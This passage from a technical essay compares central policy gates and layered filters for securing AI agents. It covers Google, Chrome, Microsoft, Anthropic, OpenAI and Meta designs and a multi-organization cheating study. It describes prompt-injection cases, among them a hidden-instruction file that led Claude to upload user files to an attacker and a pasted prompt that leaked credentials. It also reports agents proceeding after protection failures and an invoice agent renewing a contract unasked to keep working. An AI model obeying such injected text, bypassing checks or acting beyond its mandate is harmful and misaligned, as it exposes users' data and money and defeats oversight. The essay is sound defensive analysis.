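- With only the signature check, every unsafe action went through, as if there were no defense.
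- With only the policy check, none did.

As in Leong's tests, a valid signature didn't show that the action was allowed. The policy check still blocked unsafe actions because it determined permission without relying on the validator's approval. In this test, its policy copied the known right answer for each task. The executor also refused every unsafe action with a separate hand-written policy that received only the proposed action and the resources involved.

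The evidence is narrow. The study used 60 tasks and one model, and separated the two checks in only one round of tests. The same group wrote the tasks and the policies, and its hand-written policy matched the correct answer on all 60 tasks.

Even with repeated checks, the final component still has to be right. *SecureClaw* (2026) lists what an attacker gains by taking over each trusted part of its design. A compromised gateway can disclose private data, and a compromised policy engine can approve forbidden requests. If the executor is compromised, control over actions "fails completely" because the executor is the "sole commit point". The best defense is probably to give the executor very little to do, such as looking up an account on a list and calling the bank.

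A central component may also stop responding. KAIROS treats a failed call to its oracle as a refusal, so an outage blocks work but lets nothing through. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) found that when agents called a protection service and it failed, they often finished the task unprotected. In 68 runs, they continued even though a signature-verification tool had returned a valid negative result. The gate has to block the action, because an agent may ignore a warning.

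### When another party owns the gate

Everything so far assumes that the gate's owner is honest, which is reasonable when one company runs both the agents and the gate. It is less reasonable when a buyer's agent deals with a seller's agent, because one side or a third party has to own the gate. Zou and colleagues' registry has this problem because anyone with its signing key can forge an identity for any agent.

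*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) simulated a dishonest owner. Ten agents lived in a town where they could work, talk, vote and commit crimes such as theft and intimidation. In the last of four studies, the researchers divided the agents among three organizations. The rules forbade every crime, and an agent could report any crime that got through.

In the central version, one organization ran the check, held the only log and judged the reports. When it cheated, it skipped the check for its own agents, deleted their crimes from the log and filed false reports against other organizations' agents. In the shared version, each organization ran the check itself and kept a copy of a signed record. An action took effect only if every organization except the acting agent's accepted it, and a report succeeded only if every organization except the accused agent's found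 the crime in the record.

The totals for five runs of each version were:

| Version | Crimes that took effect | Crime attempts refused | False reports upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central host, honest | 0 | 69 | None filed |
| Central host, cheating | 71 | 6 | 55 of 55 |
| Shared record, all honest | 0 | 88 | None filed |
| Shared record, one organization cheating | 0 | 129 | 0 of 55 |

The cheating host also rejected all 42 complaints that agents filed about crimes by its own side. With the shared record, the same organization declared its agents' crimes acceptable 79 times, and the other two organizations rejected that declaration every time.

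The honest host did just as well as the shared record, which a defender of central boundaries could cite. Hyland-Wood and colleagues agree, but argue that the other parties cannot tell whether a host is honest. The agents didn't solve that problem for those parties. They filed more complaints on the second day than on the first, although the host had upheld none, and no agent proposed removing anyone from the cheating organization.

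The researchers expected the main result from the design of the rules, so the runs mostly confirm that the software followed them. All the agents used the same Grok model, and one agent, instructed to create conflict, committed all 71 crimes. The researchers scripted the cheating, and no agent could attack the record itself. Two of the three authors designed the underlying protocol and all three designed its system of rules, but they registered their plans in advance and published the code and data.

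The experiment also left out some obvious ways to cheat. The dishonest organization still applied the rules fairly to the other two. It could have blocked their legitimate actions, since an action needs everyone else's acceptance, or denied finding a real crime that one committed against the other. The study also didn't test two organizations cheating together. The parties give up some privacy by sharing the record, since each holds a copy of every entry.

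In the shared version, every action had to satisfy the same rules at each of the other organizations. These were layered checks with different owners, so they aren't evidence for scattered checks that each guard a different route. Layered checks work against a dishonest owner because the owners don't share an interest in the same lie. But if the shared rules omit the user's supplier list, every organization can still accept the false account number.

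## How do deployed agents combine a central boundary with local checks?

Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each published an account of how to secure agents. All five companies combine fixed rules outside the model with filters, the model's own training and questions to the user. They differ mainly in where they put the fixed rules and how much they leave to a model.

### Google's policy engine and Chrome's critic

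*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) describes a policy engine that intercepts every action an agent proposes and allows it, blocks it or asks the user. Its rules can consider how much money is involved, whether the action is reversible, and whether the agent has just read untrusted data. One example rule blocks purchases over $500 and asks the user about those between $100 and $500. The engine is both a central decision point and a central enforcement point, and it uses no model for either role.

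According to the paper, such rules are also hard to write for a large set of tools and often lack context. For example, sending an email after reading a document may be what the user asked for or a leak. Google therefore adds a second layer of models. It trains the main model on known attacks, uses small classifiers to look for instructions in data, and may have another model predict whether a plan will end badly.

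Chrome's agent, which clicks and types on websites for the user, gives a model a bigger part in the central decision. Parker (2025) explains in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that the planner reads web pages, so an injection can reach it. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, approves or rejects each action before the browser carries it out. The critic receives a description of the action but no unfiltered page text. After a rejection, the planner tries again, and it can return control to the user if it keeps failing.

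Willison's dual-model design keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans. Chrome lets its planner read that text, so the agent can respond to what it finds on a page, but keeps it away from the critic, the model that checks the planner's proposed actions. An attacker may still control the planner and therefore choose what the critic judges, and Parker claims only that web content can't poison the critic directly. If a page displayed a false account number, a proposal to pay it would look much like the payment the user wanted, so the critic would probably approve it.

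Chrome also limits which sites the agent may use. The design has one set of sites the agent may read and another where it may also click and type. A gating function that never reads page content decides whether a new site is relevant to the task. The browser can then enforce the limit by not sending the model any text from other sites, such as an advertisement embedded in a page. The first release tracked only the second set. In August 2026, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) described the critic, the site limits and the user approvals again, but didn't mention two separate sets.

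Some of Chrome's checks are fixed code. The agent asks before it opens any site on a list that includes banks, and it can follow an address written by the model only if the address is already known and public. For purchases and messages, Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause". Unlike a call to a payment tool, which always makes a payment, a click in a browser could do anything, so something has to recognize which clicks spend money.

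### Labels in Microsoft's products

Microsoft (2025) uses spotlighting and a classifier called Prompt Shields to make injections less likely to work, and designs its products assuming that some will still work. It also blocks known ways of leaking data, such as through image addresses. In Outlook, Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to send it. Microsoft calls a defense deterministic if it guarantees that a particular attack will fail, but the guarantee covers only the attack the designers had in mind. For example, the link filter in the EchoLeak case missed one way of writing a link.

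In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES, its labeling system, to Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. FIDES is experimental, and developers have to switch it on. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports. A hostile report tells the agent to read a file of secrets and post the contents as a public comment. The agent is allowed to read the file, but the framework then labels the conversation private and blocks the comment or asks the user.

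The framework makes this decision centrally, but it relies on each tool's author to label the tool's results and state what data it accepts. Tools without labels currently count as trusted, and Microsoft has asked developers whether they should count as untrusted instead.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes how labels can travel between programs through the Model Context Protocol. GitHub's server can label text from public repositories as untrusted and public, and text from private ones as trusted and private. GitHub's command-line coding agent can check these labels before a tool call, but only for selected tools and when an experimental setting is on. The labels are also rather coarse. If a private repository contains a file copied from a stranger's project, an injection in that file would get the trusted label.

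In June 2026, Microsoft proposed the Agent Control Specification, a common format for policies. Its customers had been spreading their rules over prompts, application code, classifiers and framework-specific hooks. Under the proposal, a security team writes one policy file, and the agent's program consults it at eight points, including before each tool call and before the final answer. Like the Linux hooks, this design has one decision point and many enforcement points, and it works only if the program consults the policy at each of them. The specification also keeps no record between calls, so the program has to report what the agent has read so far. If it leaves out a stranger's email, a rule about untrusted data won't apply.

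### Sandboxes and credentials at Anthropic

Anthropic puts most of its fixed rules around the environment where the agent's code runs. Its *How we contain Claude across products* explains why approvals and training weren't enough. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approved about 93% of permission requests. On one benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5–6% of cases after 100 adaptive attempts.

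Claude Code can run commands in a sandbox that the operating system enforces. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, a command in the sandbox can change files only in the working folder and reach the network only through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks the destination. These limits also cover any script the command starts. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut permission requests by 84%. Cowork, an agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine instead, because Anthropic doesn't expect its users to be able to judge shell commands. Microsoft (2026) is building similar containment, called Execution Containers, into Windows.

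Anthropic also keeps credentials out of the sandbox. When Claude Code on the web sends code to GitHub, a proxy checks that the code is going to the permitted branch and only then attaches the real access token. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a similar proxy for outside tools that fetches the token from a vault and makes the call itself. A script that goes around the proxy has no token, so the service should reject its request. Similarly, OpenSSH's unprivileged process can't sign anything without the monitor because it doesn't have the key.

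Cowork's proxy allowed traffic to Anthropic's own service because the product needs it. An outside researcher showed that a file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and the attacker's key for that service. Claude used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's account, and the proxy let the upload through because the destination was on its list. Anthropic now thinks of each entry on the list as permission to use every function at that address. The repaired proxy accepts only requests with the session's own token. It runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's, so only the local machine has the information needed for the check.

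A check can also run too late. Claude Code used to read a project's settings before asking the user whether to trust the project's folder, so a hostile project could run a command at startup. The fix was to read the settings only after the user answered.

In an internal exercise, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt contained ordinary setup steps, along with an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Filters had little to detect because the instruction came from the user. A network rule or a block on the credentials folder would have stopped the attack.

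Network rules also have gaps. Anthropic warns in its documentation that by default the sandbox's proxy relies on the host name a program supplies and doesn't decrypt the traffic. Code in the sandbox may therefore be able to reach hosts that aren't on the allowed list.

### Links in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most attacks on ChatGPT try to make it send information from a conversation to a stranger, and that most fail because the model refuses. When the model doesn't refuse, a mechanism called Safe Url checks whether the agent is about to send information from the conversation. If so, it either shows the information to the user for approval or blocks the request.

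According to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), the agent may fetch a web address automatically only if an independent web crawler has already recorded that exact address. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, so an address that contains someone's secret is unlikely to be in its records. OpenAI decided that a list of trusted sites would not be enough, partly because a trusted site may redirect the agent to another one. An attacker who owns many public pages could probably still leak a little information through which page the agent opens, but that is much harder than putting a password in an address.

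### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a design rule for developers, based partly on Willison's "lethal trifecta". Within one session, an agent that works without supervision should have at most two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrusted inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

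An agent that needs to read untrusted input, use private data and communicate with outsiders requires a person's approval or another reliable form of validation. Meta's example is an email assistant that a spam message tries to turn against its user. The developer can remove one of the three capabilities by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, giving it no real private data, or letting it write only to trusted recipients unless a person checks the draft. An agent may also change which capabilities it has during a session, for example by permanently giving up outside communication before it opens internal systems.

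The invoice assistant has all three properties, since it reads a stranger's PDF (A), has access to a bank account (B) and can pay (C). Trying to remove A by accepting invoices only from known suppliers would fail if an attacker took over a supplier's mailbox. Restricting payments to accounts the user has entered works better, because that restriction doesn't depend on who wrote the email.

The rule is easy to apply, but it is coarse. It treats a new session as a fresh start, which is correct only if the agent doesn't reload a prompt injection from memory. Meta acknowledges that the rule also doesn't address false information in the agent's answers.

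The designs divide the work as follows:

| Design | Central decision | Local work | Left to a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's policy engine | Whether to allow, block or ask about an action | Display code sanitizes the agent's output | Planning, and attacks that no rule covers |
| Chrome's agent | Whether an action fits the request, and which sites are relevant | The browser enforces site limits and guards passwords | Planning, and the critic's judgment |
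| Agent Framework with FIDES | Whether the labels permit a tool call | Tools label their results and state what they accept | Planning, and reading hidden text |
| Claude Code and Cowork | Which files and network addresses code may reach | Proxies check tokens and branches | Choosing actions within those limits |
| ChatGPT | Whether the agent may send data or open a link without asking | Sandboxes watch apps for unexpected traffic | Refusing most attacks |
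| Rule of Two | Which properties a session may have | Tools or approvals restrict the missing property | Everything within the permitted properties |

### Jobs that stay local

Escaping has to happen where a program displays the text, since the right escaping depends on the destination. Díaz and colleagues assign escaping to the component that renders the agent's reply. A policy engine may approve a reply without information about whether it will appear in a web page or a spreadsheet cell. The escaping rules can still come from a shared library.

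Only a file format's parser can check whether a file follows that format. A malformed PDF could exploit a bug in the parser before the policy engine receives any action to check. The parser should therefore reject files with impossible lengths or unexpected embedded content and run without access to credentials or the network.

Misleading text can do harm without any tool call. Suppose the assistant's summary repeats a false claim from the supplier's email that the supplier's bank details have changed. The user may then change the supplier list by hand, and the attacker's account will pass every later check. A central policy could prevent this only by hiding the email's contents, which would make the assistant useless for reading email. The display can help by showing which statements came from the email, and the page for editing the supplier list can include a reminder to confirm new details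 by phone. OpenAI points out that detecting such an attack is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

### The invoice assistant as a combined design

Suppose the user picks the supplier from their list before the assistant reads any email. The designer can then aim for a precise claim: *for each request, the assistant makes at most one payment of no more than $2,000, to the account on file for the chosen supplier, unless the user approves something else.*

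A policy service decides whether each action is allowed. The payment tool, the mail tool and the memory writer each request a decision before they act, and they do not act if they receive no response. The assistant and any code it writes run in a sandbox, while the tools run outside it. A proxy at the edge of the network holds the bank's access token and accepts payment requests only from the payment tool.

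| Part | What it does | Does the payment claim depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy service | Compares the supplier, amount and number of payments with the user's request | Yes |
| Payment tool | Gets a decision, then pays exactly the account that the service approved | Yes |
| Sandbox and network proxy | Stop the assistant's code from reaching the bank or the other parts directly | Yes |
| Identity library and supplier list | Establish who is giving orders and which accounts that person entered | Yes |
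| Approval screen | Shows the exact account and amount for any exception | Yes |
| Escaping library | Stops the assistant's reply from running code | Yes, if the reply shares a page with the approval button |
| Mail tool and memory writer | Restrict recipients and record where saved data came from | No, but they protect private data and later tasks |
| PDF parser | Rejects malformed files | No, if it runs in the sandbox |
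| Filters, spotlighting and the model's training | Catch or resist hostile text | No, they only reduce the number of attempts |

The policy service stops the false account number and the second transfer. If an injection makes the assistant write a script that contacts the bank directly, the proxy rejects the request.

OpenAI's customer guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) describes an invoice agent that tries to renew a document-signing subscription that is about to lapse, so that it can keep working. The company may permit both the vendor and the amount, but nobody asked the agent to enter into a new contract. In the combined design, the policy service would refuse the renewal because the user had picked a different supplier. If the user had picked that vendor, the service would have to distinguish an existing bill from a new commitment, in addition to checking the payee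 and the amount.

OpenAI recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. The payment tool does this, although the rules it enforces come from the central service. The mail tool needs a similar restriction. The confirmation can be a fixed sentence sent to the supplier's address on file, so an injection can't add the user's bank balance to it.

The claim does not rule out every way to lose money. An attacker who controls the supplier's mailbox can inflate the bill to $2,000, although the money would go to the real supplier. The approval screen is the weakest of the parts that the claim depends on, so the assistant should rarely need it.

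### The case for layers

Engineers who prefer layered filtering argue that a strict boundary can't distinguish a useful action from a harmful one when both use the same tool. Díaz and colleagues argue that traditional restrictions lack the context that versatile agents need and can make those agents much less useful. A model can consider what the user wanted, what the page contains and whether the next step makes sense, and developers can train it on new attacks. Parker describes the goal as making attacks difficult and costly. An attacker who needs hundreds of attempts may give up or get caught, and Chrome's automatic updates can quickly deliver a fix to users.

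OpenAI also warns that overly strict rules can make people less safe, because frequent false alarms teach users to click through warnings, and controls that interfere with legitimate work push people toward tools with less oversight. Anthropic adds that when a sandbox isn't available, the model has to compensate for the missing protection.

These are good arguments for having filters, and the low success rates on recent models support them. But the same companies don't recommend relying on filters alone for serious actions. Díaz and colleagues call model-based defenses inadequate on their own for critical or irreversible actions. OpenAI says advisory checks should never be the only protection against effects that must not happen automatically. Anthropic's automatic review of Claude Code's actions catches only about 83% of those that go beyond what the user asked for. The remaining disagreement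 is mostly about which actions need a fixed rule. Chrome's critic is enough when an agent adds a shirt to a shopping cart, because the user can remove the wrong shirt before paying. But a bank transfer is often impossible to reverse, so the critic's approval shouldn't be enough to send one.
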